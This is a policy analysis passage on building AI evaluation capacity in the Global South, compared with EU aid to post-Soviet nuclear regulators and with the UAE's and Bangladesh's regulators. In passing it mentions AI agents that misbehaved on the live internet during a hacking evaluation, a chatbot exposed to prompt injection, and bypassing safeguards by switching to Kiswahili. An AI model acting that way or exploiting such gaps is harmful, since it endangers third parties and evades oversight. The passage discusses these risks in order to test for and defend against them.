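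The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a looser arrangement of fifteen organisations, launched at India's AI summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year: multilingual benchmarks, a taxonomy of gender harms, guidance on public procurement, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI health tools help clinicians. A speaker from the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such work should catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and a chatbot that misunderstands it could miss an emergency.

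The network does not seem to have published a budget or any results from these projects. At the launch, one of its founders, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian university IIT Madras, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Civil society groups also cannot make anyone show them a system, as Amnesty found in Telangana. The procurement project may therefore be the most useful, because a ministry can put a right to test into a contract before signing it.

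### Do the two priorities compete?

Testing systems already in use and testing frontier models compete very little for access. Testing an unreleased frontier model requires a foreign developer's permission, while a ministry can open its own records and require its suppliers to do the same. Competition for money is more likely, because the same donors pay for both. Britain and Canada fund the Cape Town hub. With private partners, they also fund a separate £2.75 million programme of experiments on which AI tools work in Africa and Asia.

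A shortage of staff is probably the main constraint. Jonathan Shock co-leads the hub and directs the university's AI initiative. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* also lists him as an affiliate of a fellowship with money for only six fellows. One person's workload is weak evidence, but where so few people do this work, a new programme will often have to recruit staff from an existing one.

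Testing a deployed system is cheaper to start than running a large benchmark. Eticas examined the Brazilian hospital system with 2,874 patient records and a free toolkit that can run on an ordinary laptop. The system's alarms were correct 39% of the time for women aged 18 to 39, compared with 68% for men of the same age. A large Stanford benchmark that Dias cites cost $38,000 in fees for closed models, plus 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. However, comparing only these costs makes testing deployed systems look better than it is. The Stanford results are useful to anyone who runs one of the 30 models covered, whereas an audit of one Brazilian hospital reveals little about others because each agrees its own alarm thresholds. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call their engagements inexpensive but give no prices.

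Whether this work prepares a team for frontier testing depends on the system being tested. The child-welfare model is a statistical formula applied to official records. By auditing it, a team learns to question what a model is built to predict and to interpret its error rates. Every evaluator needs these skills, but the team learns nothing about drawing out a language model's hidden abilities or containing an AI agent.

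Testing a chatbot is much better practice. About five of the thirteen systems that Eticas assessed with GIZ, the German development agency, are chatbots or close to it. One gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into the system's input. The joint exercise of July 2025, to which Kenya contributed its mobile-money fraud tasks, tested agents for much the same weakness. A team that learns to attack a farming chatbot is practising for harder tests, on a system that its own government may be able to get fixed. Deployed systems built on language models look like the best place to start for a state with few testers.

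### Risks that cross borders

A country that tests only its own welfare software is still exposed to frontier models built elsewhere. The agents that misbehaved during the British institute's hacking evaluation in July 2026 were acting on the live internet, so their targets could have been in any country. A group has already used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election, according to an OpenAI finding cited by Segun and colleagues.

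This is a good reason to worry about frontier models, but it is a weaker reason for every state to test them. If Ghana measured a new model's hacking ability, it would probably get much the same result as Britain, and the test would not make the model less dangerous. Ghana mainly needs to hear the result early and have someone who understands it well enough to warn the banks. That requires a few people with frontier expertise, not an institute.

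Other countries may not share what they find. Britain lost early access to some American models in September 2026, so a country with less influence in Washington can't count on a timely warning. Pooling resources would help. A regional institute of the kind Orembo and Segun et al. want could keep a small team to test frontier models for the whole continent, while national bodies test the systems their own ministries buy.

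Such an institute could also offer in return to check models' safeguards in African languages, which few testers elsewhere can do. If a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, anyone in the world with a translation tool can get round it by using Kiswahili.

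## European aid to nuclear regulators after Chernobyl

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Armenia and other successor states inherited Soviet-designed reactors and needed their own regulators to license and inspect them. Western European governments had good reason to help, because fallout from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, had crossed their borders, and fallout from another accident could too.

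Like the AI institutes of states without a frontier lab, these regulators had to judge technology developed largely elsewhere. Ukraine's nuclear plants, for example, relied on design institutes and fuel factories that were mostly in Russia. Unlike an AI institute, however, Ukraine's regulator could keep a reactor shut by refusing a licence.

### Where the money went

Two of the EU's general aid programmes included nuclear safety. Phare helped the countries of central and eastern Europe, and Tacis helped the former Soviet states and Mongolia. In 2007 the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation took over from Tacis and extended the aid to countries anywhere outside the EU. The Phare figure below comes from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, and the other figures come from the European Commission's *Evaluation of the implementation of the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation*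 (2011) and the European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026).

| Programme | Period | Money set aside for nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|
| Phare | 1990–1994 | 100 million ecus |
| Tacis | 1991–2006 | about €1.3 billion |
| Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation | 2007–2013 | €524 million |
| Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation | 2014–2020 | €295 million |
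| Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation | 2021–2027 | €300 million |

The ecu was the EU's accounting unit until 1999, when the euro replaced it at one to one.

Ukraine received half of the Tacis money and half of the budget for 2007–2013, according to Pauwels, Daures and colleagues (2017). Russia was the other main recipient until it declined to sign the financing agreements for 2007 and 2008, and the Commission cancelled eleven projects there. By 2010 the programme had spread to more than fifteen countries, including Egypt, Jordan and Vietnam, which were still only planning nuclear power.

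Official documents give different totals for Tacis. The Commission reported committing more than €1.3 billion between 1991 and 2006. *External evaluation report on the implementation of Council Regulation (EURATOM) N.300/20047* (Vrijen, Kelly and Leroy, 2011), prepared for the Commission, puts the amount spent at €857 million. Part of the gap is probably the difference between money committed and money paid out, since some Tacis projects ran until 2010 and the Commission cancelled others. The smaller figure also refers to spending on "hundreds of projects", so it may exclude the EU's large payments into international funds for Chernobyl. Neither document itemises the difference. The larger figure is therefore best read as what the EU promised, and the smaller as a rough estimate of what its projects cost.

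Regulators received only a small part of this aid. Of the €193.5 million that the Commission allocated to 50 projects for 2007–2009, €26.5 million, or about 14%, went to strengthening regulatory authorities. Individual projects were cheap by nuclear standards. The European Commission's *AR/RA01 Transf Western Regulatory Method*, a project of 1998–2000 to improve the organisation and performance of Armenia's regulator, cost about €233,000. By comparison, the new steel arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor and related works cost €2.2 billion.

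### Equipment, advice and joint licensing

Much of the early money went to equipment for nuclear plants. Western European utilities also sent staff to the plants to advise on running them safely, and consultants helped regulators draft rules and plan inspections. In a later scheme, foreign specialists trained and tutored the staff of regulators in many countries.

At first, the plants cared mostly about the equipment. The Integration Consortium's *Report on the Progress in the Implementation of the Tacis Nuclear Safety* (2006), written by monitors working for the Commission, states that recipients in the 1990s did not consider the advice very important. Plant managers later came to value it, and after 2007 the Commission moved most of its aid away from equipment.

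The help to regulators depended heavily on technical support organisations. These organisations check a reactor operator's calculations, such as how hot the fuel would get if a pump failed, before the regulator decides whether the reactor may run. Singapore's university centre does similar work for the board that sets the country's AI policy. In the 1990s France and Germany had large, experienced technical support organisations, and their joint company, Riskaudit, managed nearly all the Tacis projects for regulators.

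The most distinctive form of help was joint licensing, known as "2+2". When the operator of a plant in Ukraine or Russia wanted to install a safety upgrade, a Western utility helped it prepare the licence documents, and Western technical support organisations helped the regulator examine them. The operator and regulator then went through the application in steps, discussing the technical points at each one. The local regulator remained responsible for the final rules and decisions.

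Early attempts failed because the two sides could not agree on an approach. With experience the method caught on, and regulators began to use it for upgrades that the EU had not paid for, which is fairly good evidence that they found it useful.

Joint licensing also had a practical weakness, because a regulator could practise only on the applications it received. When a plant fell behind with an upgrade, the regulator's foreign advisers had no documents to review and their contract needed extending. One donor was also paying the advisers to both the applicant and the regulator. This probably made cooperation easier, but it may also have made the regulator less likely to reject an application outright.

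### The auditors' verdict in 1998

The EU's auditors examined the first years of the aid in the European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No.25/98 concerning operations undertaken by the EU* (1999), which covers Phare and Tacis from 1990 to 1997 and first came out in November 1998. Of the 850 million ecus that the Commission had allocated to nuclear safety, it had spent less than half, according to Nuclear Engineering International. (This sum has nothing to do with the €857 million above. It covers both programmes, stops in 1997 and counts allocations.)

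The Court's president, Bernhard Friedmann, told the European Parliament that, as of late 1997, nobody could tell whether nuclear safety had improved. The Commission had awarded about a third of the technical assistance, worth 192 million ecus, without tender. Some Western consultancies had priced their contracts at Western rates and then hired Eastern European experts, whose fees were about a fifteenth as high. The auditors also criticised the emphasis on equipment and the constant staff turnover in the unit that ran the programme. WISE (1998), an anti-nuclear group, quotes a further finding that the Commission had not agreed with the recipients on which Russian reactors would close or on what conditions the others could keep running.

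The Commission accepted some of the Court's criticism. CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety* reports that it admitted delays and poor management, and that a lack of staff had led it to rely on outside consultants even to draw up the programmes. But it argued that the Court had judged it by the wrong standard, because the aid was only meant to help the recipients meet their own responsibilities, not to bring Soviet-designed reactors up to international standards. Closing or modernising all 65 reactors would cost 50 to 60 billion euros, and the Commission was giving around 100 million a year. It was particularly pleased to have strengthened the national regulators.

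The Commission was right about the scale, since at 100 million a year even the lower estimate would have taken 500 years to pay. But its reply did not address the finding about measurement. If the aid was meant to help regulators do their job, somebody had to check whether they were doing it better, and the Commission's satisfaction could not replace that check.

### Scoring six regulators

The European Commission's *TAREG 01/01 Support operational safety* describes a contract that ran from November 2003 to December 2006, in which experts assessed the nuclear regulators of Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. The experts first looked at what each regulator had done about the recommendations of earlier Commission missions. They then scored it on a set of indicators and compared the result with its condition in 1992 and 1997.

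The nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had developed the indicators in a pilot project to judge how efficiently and effectively a nuclear regulator works. The experts adapted them slightly to each country and added one for independence from unjustified outside influence. They scored each regulator together with its technical support organisation, partly because no such organisations had existed in these countries in 1992.

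Adding independence was sensible, because a regulator can be technically excellent and still approve whatever its energy ministry wants. The Commission reports that the two methods gave consistent results, and that the scoring showed lasting improvements that any independent observer could verify. However, the improvements are hard to verify from the Commission's published summary, which gives no score for any of the six countries. The contractor wrote separate reports on Russia, Ukraine and Armenia, but the summary leaves out their findings. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary which regulator improved most, or whether any of them became more independent.

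The assessors were also far from neutral. The contractor, Riskaudit, had managed nearly all the aid whose effects it was judging. Under the same contract it drafted proposals for future aid projects, and the study recommended continuing the aid in some areas. The AI equivalent would be a rich country's institute training staff from a poorer country's institute, grading them and then proposing the next course.

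Few outsiders knew these regulators well enough to judge them, and the experts' familiarity with each country must have helped them notice real changes. But people from the same circle applied both methods, so the agreement between the two is weak support for the result. The OECD's indicators date from 2004, so somebody had to score the regulators' state in 1992 from documents and memory. The study also didn't compare these countries with one that had received no help. Regulators in all six countries might have improved during the 1990s anyway, as new states became more established.

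### How Ukraine's regulator learned by licensing

Ukraine is the best-documented success. It had fifteen working reactors that supplied about half its electricity, along with the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl and three others there to close down. In 1993 the EU began supporting Ukraine's regulator and a young technical support organisation, the State Scientific and Technical Centre for Nuclear and Radiation Safety.

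In one early project of learning by licensing, from 1996 to 1998, Ukraine's regulator had to prepare for the dismantling of the three intact reactors at Chernobyl, which it had never done before. According to the European Commission's *Support to the Ukrainian Regulatory Authority*, Western support organisations first wrote technical guidelines for each part of the work. The Ukrainians drafted their own regulations, and the Western experts commented on them. When the plant submitted specifications for new facilities, the two sides assessed them together and discussed them at technical meetings. The Ukrainians then revised their drafts and had them assessed again before the drafts went to the ministry for approval. Under a parallel agreement with France, Ukrainian staff also visited French plants at different stages of dismantling.

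The project cost about €950,000. It produced eleven Ukrainian regulatory documents, on subjects from safety reports to inspection procedures, and assessments of a planned store for spent fuel and a planned plant for treating liquid waste. Rules on when radioactive waste can leave regulatory control took effect in November 1997, before the project ended. Ukraine needed this work anyway, unlike the certificates that training courses usually produce.

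Other European Commission projects followed without a long break. *U3.01 /98 (UK/RA/04)*, from 2001 to 2004, aimed to consolidate the earlier work. *Licensing related assessment of on-site assistance projects* paid Western organisations to support joint licensing from 2003 to 2007. In 2004 Ukraine started up two new reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rovno 4, which still needed safety upgrades. The Commission then funded eleven technical tasks, mostly related to those upgrades, in a project that lasted until 2010.

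Pauwels and colleagues describe how the Ukrainian support organisation's role changed over these years. It began by receiving consultants, equipment and training, and later worked as a local subcontractor on EU projects. After 2010 it joined the Western organisations as an equal partner in several consortia that advised regulators, and it helped to train staff from other countries. By then it was also doing demanding analysis of its own. When scientists in Kharkiv built an experimental neutron source with American help, the organisation modelled the physics of the reactor core and calculated how its temperature would change in a fault. The EU supported this work, but the organisation could not have copied the results from an existing licence because the design was new.

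Pauwels and colleagues all worked for the Commission and published their account in a journal that the Ukrainian organisation produces, so it is probably somewhat generous. Other evidence supports their account, however. The Western European regulators' association admitted Ukraine as a full member in 2015, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, sent a peer review mission to the regulator in June 2008 (IAEA, 2008).

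The plants' safety records also improved. The Integration Consortium reports that events at Ukrainian plants serious enough to be rated on the international scale fell from over 50 before 2000 to 25 in 2004, most of them at the lowest level. Failures of safety systems fell from over 50 to 12. These figures reflect the aid's purpose more directly than a count of regulations does. But the plants also had more money in those years, had started to pay their staff on time and could afford more training, and no one has separated the effect of these changes from the regulator's.

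In 2010 a joint study by the Commission, the UN agency and Ukraine concluded that Ukrainian reactors met most international safety standards, but it counted upgrades that the operator had only planned. By the end of 2024 the operator had completed 84% of them, according to the European Court of Auditors. War explains much of the recent delay, but the operator had finished only 81% by the end of 2021, before the full-scale Russian invasion.

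The projects' main lasting results were a body of regulations, a step-by-step licensing process and an organisation whose staff could do the analysis. The European Commission (2017) also lists a training centre for the managers and maintenance staff of Ukraine's plant operator. Equipment without a clear owner was less durable. Tacis supplied Russia, Belarus and Ukraine with systems for exchanging radiation data in an emergency, but Ukraine's had stopped working by 2006 because nobody had settled which authority was responsible for it.

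Several conditions in Ukraine favoured this result. With fifteen reactors to oversee, the regulator regularly had real decisions to make, and the law required its approval. The support organisation kept local experts employed between foreign contracts. The help also lasted for decades, though part of the support organisation's income still came from Brussels through its later work in EU consortia. Most AI institutes lack the first condition, since little depends on their tests. A joint test would be more like licensing work if a bank supervisor or purchasing ministry in the learning country had already agreed to act on the result.

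### The auditors return in 2026

The European Court of Auditors examined the aid again nearly three decades after its first report, in 1998. It reviewed 14 of the 173 contracts that the Commission had funded between 2014 and 2024, in Ukraine, Armenia, Iran and Central Asia. Its overall verdict was more favourable this time. It found that the Commission had generally chosen projects that responded to real safety needs, and that the aid had helped to finish some very difficult works at Chernobyl.

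Only two of the fourteen contracts delivered on time. Seven finished late, four were still running and had missed milestones, and one expired without delivering any of its main outputs. The delays ranged from 11 months to four years. Some began before any work did. After deciding to fund two Iranian contracts, the Commission took 16 months to conclude one and 53 months to conclude the other. Vrijen and colleagues had already complained in 2011 that approved projects typically took two to three years to start, and that even projects for regulators, which needed no tender, were slow.

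A three-year delay would be far more harmful in AI evaluation. Reactor physics changes little in that time, but a course on testing AI models that started three years after approval would teach methods for models that few people still use.

The auditors had more serious doubts about whether results would last. None of the grant agreements they examined set a minimum period for which recipients had to use or maintain what the EU had paid for. The contract that delivered nothing was supposed to set up a shared system for monitoring water near old uranium mines in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Without it, the three countries have no early warning if contamination crosses a border. Uzbekistan did not make an agency responsible for looking after its cleaned-up sites until November 2025.

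In Ukraine, war has threatened the results of earlier aid. Russian forces damaged or looted equipment, and the EU has allocated over €15 million since 2022, mainly to restore it. In February 2025 a drone hit the arch at Chernobyl, and the arch no longer serves its purpose and needs major repairs. No sustainability clause would have prevented this damage, but it suggests an advantage of investing in people and rules, which a government can move or copy more easily than a building.

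The auditors' criticism of monitoring is the most relevant to building evaluation capacity. The Commission normally asks each project to list its aims in a table, with indicators, starting values and targets. Nine of the fourteen contracts had such a table, but seven of those nine concentrated on outputs, such as a course or a machine, rather than outcomes, such as a regulator catching more of an operator's mistakes. At most two of the fourteen contracts therefore tracked whether the aid had made anything safer. Outside monitors, who look more closely at results, had reviewed only five.

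This was surprising, because the Commission seemed to have fixed the problem long before. Vrijen and colleagues noted that some Tacis projects for regulators had lacked performance indicators, and reported with approval that all projects now had measurable ones. Both findings can be true, because a measurable indicator may only count the people who attended a course. Evaluators used such counts too. To assess effectiveness and impact, Scalia, Jehee and colleagues (2017), in *External Evaluation of the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation*, chose indicators that included the numbers of laws and trainees, and the share of planning documents that discussed sustainability, though discussing it does not necessarily make a project more likely to survive.

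Outcomes in nuclear safety are difficult to measure, in part because serious accidents are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence of how good the regulator is. The Integration Consortium concluded in 2006 that nobody could measure safety culture directly, and considered international reviews probably the best way to judge progress. The Court also recommends a much simpler check, in which the Commission finds out after a project ends whether the recipient is still using what the project delivered, and visits if necessary. A donor could do the same with an AI institute by returning a year after the last course and asking its staff to test a new model without help.

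The auditors found monitoring weakest where the EU had lent money. Between 2017 and 2021 the Commission paid Ukraine's plant operator a €300 million loan for safety upgrades without confirming that the operator had already spent the money on them. It relied on reports from a consultant hired by another lender, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The consultant reported repeated breaches of the loan's terms, including the operator's failure to show that its electricity revenues covered its safety costs. The Commission could not show the auditors that it had considered what to do about these breaches. By the end of 2021 the operator had received the full €300 million but had spent only €235 million of it on the upgrades.

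### Armenia's reactor

Armenia's only nuclear plant, at Metsamor, opened in 1976. The government closed both reactors in 1989 as a precaution, after a major earthquake the year before. In the energy crisis that followed, people had electricity for a few hours a day, if at all. The country restarted the newer reactor in 1995, and it still supplies up to 35% of Armenia's electricity.

The EU has supported the plant since 1996 and the regulator since the 1990s. In 2008 the Commission concluded that the reactor could never fully meet international safety standards and said it should close as soon as possible. Yet between 2014 and 2024 it allocated more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator for further upgrades and for work on extending the reactor's life, most recently until 2031. The Court of Auditors says that this in effect contradicted the Commission's own objective, and that the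 Commission had no comprehensive plan for shutting the plant down.

The Commission's position is easier to defend than the auditors suggest. Whether to close the reactor was Armenia's decision, as the auditors acknowledge, and Armenia had little to replace it with. If the reactor was going to run anyway, its neighbours were safer with better equipment and a more competent regulator. But each upgrade also made the next extension easier to justify, and the auditors themselves list the licence extension to 2031 among the aid's tangible results.

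Some of the support also weakened the separation between the regulator and the plant. EU rules at the time barred the programme from giving equipment to plant operators, so the Commission paid for mobile diesel generators that formally belonged to the regulator. They were meant to keep the plant's safety systems running in an emergency. A regulator that owns some of a plant's emergency equipment is badly placed to judge whether that equipment is adequate. The Commission had also not checked whether the plant, which earns money by selling electricity, could have paid for its own upgrades. Armenia was eligible for EU loans for such purchases, but nobody used them.

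After about three decades of help, neither Armenia's nuclear regulator nor its nuclear plant can manage alone. Both still have shortages of staff or expertise, which specialists from the EU, the UN agency, Germany, Russia and the United States have partly filled. At the end of 2024, five EU projects worth about €12 million were under way. The Commission often hired experts by the day without first defining what they should produce, and two of the four such contracts led to follow-up contracts. Advisers hired this way can be very useful to an overstretched regulator, but they have little reason to make themselves unnecessary.

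The design of the aid probably does not explain the whole difference between Armenia and Ukraine. Armenia received far less money, and a country with a single reactor can hardly offer careers to experts in every branch of nuclear engineering. In 2011, Vrijen and colleagues were already worried that Armenia's regulator had too few staff to absorb all the help on offer. A small regulator may always need to use outside specialists, which need not be a failure if it can choose them and understand their advice. Many AI institutes will be more like Armenia's regulator than Ukraine's, with a few dozen staff and more foreign offers of training than people to send.

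## Nuclear regulators in countries that import their reactors: the United Arab Emirates and Bangladesh

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought its first nuclear plant from South Korea, and Bangladesh bought its first from Russia. Each country had to build a regulator that could license the plant. Neither regulator had assessed a power reactor before, while the vendor and its home regulator knew the design well. A new AI institute has the same disadvantage when it tests a frontier lab's model, and unlike these regulators, it cannot refuse a licence.

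### How the UN agency judges readiness

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Milestones Approach* guides countries new to nuclear power through three phases, each ending in a milestone. At the first, the country is ready to make an informed commitment to nuclear power. At the second it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract for its first plant, and at the third to operate it. In every phase the country works through the same 19 issues, including financing, the electricity grid, training and the regulator, and reaches the milestone once it has completed that phase's actions on all of them. The process takes about 10 to 15 years, according to the IAEA's *Navigating Nuclear Development*.

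A government can ask the IAEA for two kinds of review of its progress. An infrastructure review covers all 19 issues, of which the regulator is only one. A peer review mission, conducted mostly by foreign regulators, examines the regulator and the laws behind it in much more depth.

Before a peer review mission, the host regulator assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards and sends the results to the review team. The team then spends about ten days interviewing staff and officials, visiting facilities and watching inspectors at work. Where the host falls short of a standard, the team quotes the standard and makes a recommendation. It can also make suggestions, which are milder, and record good practices that other countries might copy.

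The team doesn't award a grade, and both countries' reports open with a warning against comparing the number of findings between countries. The warning is sensible, since a team that looks at more activities will find more faults. But without a grade or comparable counts, a minister or a neighbouring country has no quick way to tell a strong regulator from a weak one.

The mission to the UAE in December 2011 had thirteen experts from twelve countries, and the mission to Bangladesh in late 2022 had fifteen from ten countries, led by a Briton with an American deputy. IAEA staff supported both. Infrastructure reviews rely more on the agency's own staff. The UAE's 2018 review had five IAEA staff and outside experts from only three countries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*.

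Reviewers may come from countries that have helped the regulator they review. The 2011 team that reviewed the UAE's regulator included a South Korean while South Korea's regulator was advising it. Two members of the 2022 team that reviewed Bangladesh's regulator came from India, whose regulator had helped to train its staff. One or two people could hardly have decided the findings, but a host that wanted a more convincing review could ask for reviewers from countries that had not helped its regulator.

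An IAEA mission takes place only if the government requests it. The host also seems to decide whether to publish the report, because at the end of the 2011 mission the IAEA announced that the UAE's regulator had promised to make it public. The compulsory part of the system is mostly self-description, in reports that members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must write and other members review. The United Arab Emirates (2010) filed its first report before it had a reactor. Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, wrote that country's third full report, the *Bangladesh National Report to the 8th and 9th Review Meeting* (2022).

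Voluntary reviews can also come too late to change much. Bangladesh asked for its peer review in October 2017, a month before construction began. After two postponements, the team arrived in November 2022, five years into construction. The UAE's infrastructure review for the second phase, which is supposed to end with the country ready to seek a vendor, took place in January 2011, a year after the country had chosen one. Its peer review was better timed, because the regulator was still assessing the application to build.

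### The UAE hires from abroad

The UAE created its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), by a law of 23 September 2009. Three months later it chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah, in Abu Dhabi. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) reports that FANR issued its first licence, for selecting a site, only five months after the law, and that the plant's owner applied for permission to build in December 2010. The owner planned to pour the first concrete in July 2012 and begin commercial operation in May 2017.

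Nobody can train a reactor safety analyst from scratch on that timetable, so FANR recruited experienced people from other countries. Its first director general, William Travers, had held the most senior staff post at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Foreigners could do much of the analysis, but Emiratis kept final authority. By law, every member of FANR's board must be a UAE national, and the board appoints the director general, approves the strategy and can revoke a licence.

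FANR also used work that South Korea had already done. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which assesses the country's reactors, had reviewed Barakah's reference plant, an existing plant of the same design at Shin-Kori. FANR could draw on that review where the two plants were the same and put more of its own effort into the differences, such as the site. Medicines regulators call this practice reliance. FANR signed an arrangement with KINS in May 2010 that also covered training, advice and news of faults at other plants.

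The choice of vendor also made the rules easier to write. South Korea's nuclear regulations resemble American ones, so FANR could base its own on American and IAEA guidance and they would still suit a Korean reactor. It signed cooperation agreements with the American regulator in August 2010 and Finland's in November 2011, which gave it regulators outside South Korea to consult about a Korean design.

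The 2011 team was satisfied with most of this but worried about the pace. It asked FANR's managers whether they could build up capacity quickly enough to assess the plant, and how people would react if the project had to wait for them. The managers were certain they would not compromise safety to meet the schedule. FANR granted the construction licence in July 2012, about a year and a half after the application. The operator applied for an operating licence in March 2015, and FANR granted it for the first reactor in February 2020, almost five years later and nearly three years after the planned start of commercial operation. The regulator did not cause all of that delay, since the plant and its operators had to be ready too, but it evidently did not license the reactor just to keep to the timetable.

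Many of the team's recommendations had little to do with the reactors. The UAE had no finished policy on radioactive waste, nobody was responsible for recovering lost or abandoned radiation sources, and the emergency services had not settled who would do what in an accident. The team also warned FANR against depending too much on a few key people, and advised it to set targets for developing Emirati staff.

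According to the IAEA, a follow-up mission found that the UAE had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011. This count compares the country with its own past, which is fairer than comparing two countries, but it gives a memorandum between two agencies the same weight as a national waste policy.

### From foreign to Emirati staff

The share of FANR's staff who are UAE nationals comes from its annual reports, as summarised by Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce*, Emirates 24/7 and Lokmat Times' *Emiratis represent 74 per cent of FANR’s workforce* (2023). The last column is calculated from the other figures.

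| Year | Total staff | Emirati share | Staff from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not given | 62% | not given |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | about 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | about 64 |

The Emirati share of the nuclear regulator's workforce had reached 76% by the time all four reactors were in commercial operation, according to Gulf News' *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*. FANR's total staff grew slightly between 2018 and 2022 while its foreign staff fell by about a fifth, so Emiratis replaced some of the foreigners.

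Emirati staff came from a scholarship scheme that began before construction. In 2011 the UAE was paying for 166 students to study at home and abroad, and they had to work in the nuclear sector for five years after graduating. They could choose between the regulator and the plant's owner on comparable terms, which the 2011 team recorded as a good practice. If the plant had paid much more, FANR would probably have been left with the graduates the plant didn't want. FANR later added a one-year course that rotates new engineers and physicists through its departments. Twenty-four people have completed it since 2016, according to Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme*.

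These percentages measure nationality, not skill. They cover the whole workforce, including lawyers and administrators, so the remaining foreigners may still do the hardest safety analysis. A regulator could also reach 100% by dismissing its most skilled foreign staff. The amount of work FANR now does is a better sign of its ability. In March 2026 it reported 36 inspections at Barakah, which took almost 1,300 person-days, according to Aletihad (2026). By then it had also certified 300 people to operate the reactors. A regulator that relied on visiting advisers would struggle to sustain that workload, although an inspection count doesn't show what the inspectors noticed.

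### Bangladesh's regulator inside the ministry

Bangladesh chose its vendor before it had a separate regulator. In February 2011 it signed an agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, for two reactors at Rooppur. Until 2013 the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission, which also owns the plant, regulated nuclear safety. A 2012 act transferred that role to the new Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA). BAERA's only requirement for the choice of reactor was that it be a proven design with a reference plant. Because the Rosatom agreement was already signed, this requirement could in practice affect only which Russian design the country bought.

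BAERA can license, inspect and take some enforcement action without any other body's consent, but it needs the government's approval to issue regulations. It reports to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is also responsible for getting Rooppur built. In 2016, an IAEA infrastructure mission recommended strengthening the regulator's independence, legal authority and competence. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) concluded that BAERA's place in the ministry still did not meet the agency's independence requirement.

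The team reported potential interference but no actual interference, and it found strong support for BAERA among senior officials. In the report's summary, the team only urges the government to protect the regulator's independence. The problem, identified later in the report, is the ministry building the plant, so a host government that published only the summary would appear to have done fairly well in the review.

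BAERA had filled 147 of its 164 posts, but it was short of experienced inspectors at Rooppur. It had thirteen inspectors for the plant, of whom one lived on site and six others rotated every fifteen days. Of the six inspectors it recruited in 2015, only one remained by 2022. That inspector led the on-site team, whose other members had between seven months and two and a half years of experience. They lacked expertise in metallurgy, welding and checking welds without damaging them, all of which are very important during construction.

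The training had also favoured Rooppur at the expense of BAERA's other work. That work includes overseeing a research reactor and more than 4,800 places that use radiation sources or X-ray machines, and the inspectors for these had no formal qualification process. The chairman had to sign even routine inspection documents, which must have left little time for harder decisions.

### Borrowing Russian experts

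BAERA filled the gaps with Russian help. The ministry signed a cooperation agreement with Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, and BAERA signed a contract with VO Safety, Rostechnadzor's technical support organisation. The contract covers the review of licence documents, inspections and staff training.

When Rooppur's owner submitted a safety assessment, BAERA's staff checked that it was complete and reviewed it, sometimes with help from Bangladeshi universities. BAERA then sent the documents and its staff's comments to VO Safety for an independent review, and made the decision itself after VO Safety replied. VO Safety's experts also supported the inspectors on site.

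Many of the rules came from the vendor's country as well. Bangladesh's nuclear safety rules dated from 1997 and allowed BAERA to fill gaps with another country's rules. BAERA used IAEA standards first, then Russian and some American codes, and tried to follow the strictest where they disagreed. The 2022 team warned that this could be difficult because the codes rest on different principles. A lenient rule in one code may be safe only because of a strict rule elsewhere in the same code.

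To avoid conflicts of interest, BAERA took experts for Rooppur only from the Russian regulator, its support organisation and the regulators of other countries. This kept out private consultants who might also work for the vendor. But the Russian state owns the vendor and runs the regulator, so a Russian adviser who found a serious fault would have created trouble for a company owned by the adviser's own government. There is no evidence that this softened any review. The UAE had a similar problem, since South Korea's government controls the Korea Electric Power Corporation, but FANR had experienced staff who could question Korean conclusions.

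The 2022 team called the cooperation good but wanted BAERA to become better at understanding the advice it received. BAERA's staff showed the team examples of how they had evaluated Russian advice, but had no written procedure for doing so. They could not evaluate advice on transporting radioactive material. When a company applied to transport it, BAERA checked that the country of origin had certified the container and did no technical analysis of the design.

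BAERA did exercise its own judgement on questions about the site. Its staff noticed that the river might change course during the plant's lifetime and had a barrier added. When the builders proposed to strengthen the soil under the plant, BAERA convened Bangladeshi and foreign experts, weighed their opinions and required soil tests, structural analysis and long-term monitoring. The team singled this out as good performance for a newcomer. BAERA was strongest where local knowledge mattered, much as Kenya's testers understood mobile-money fraud better than Singapore's did.

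### Rooppur in 2026

The clearest public sign of BAERA's independence came in April 2026. The ministry had announced that workers would begin loading fuel into the first reactor on 7 April, a date Rosatom had given it, but the date passed because BAERA was still reviewing documents. The ministry's top official told a newspaper that the schedule depended entirely on the regulator, according to Nuclear Engineering International. World Nuclear News' *Operating licence issued for Bangladesh's first nuclear power unit* reports that BAERA issued the licence on 16 April.

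Nine days is a short delay for a project already more than three years late, and the regulator may have missed its deadline because it was overworked. Still, the ministry in charge of both the regulator and the plant let the regulator hold up the plant and publicly acknowledged the regulator's right to do so.

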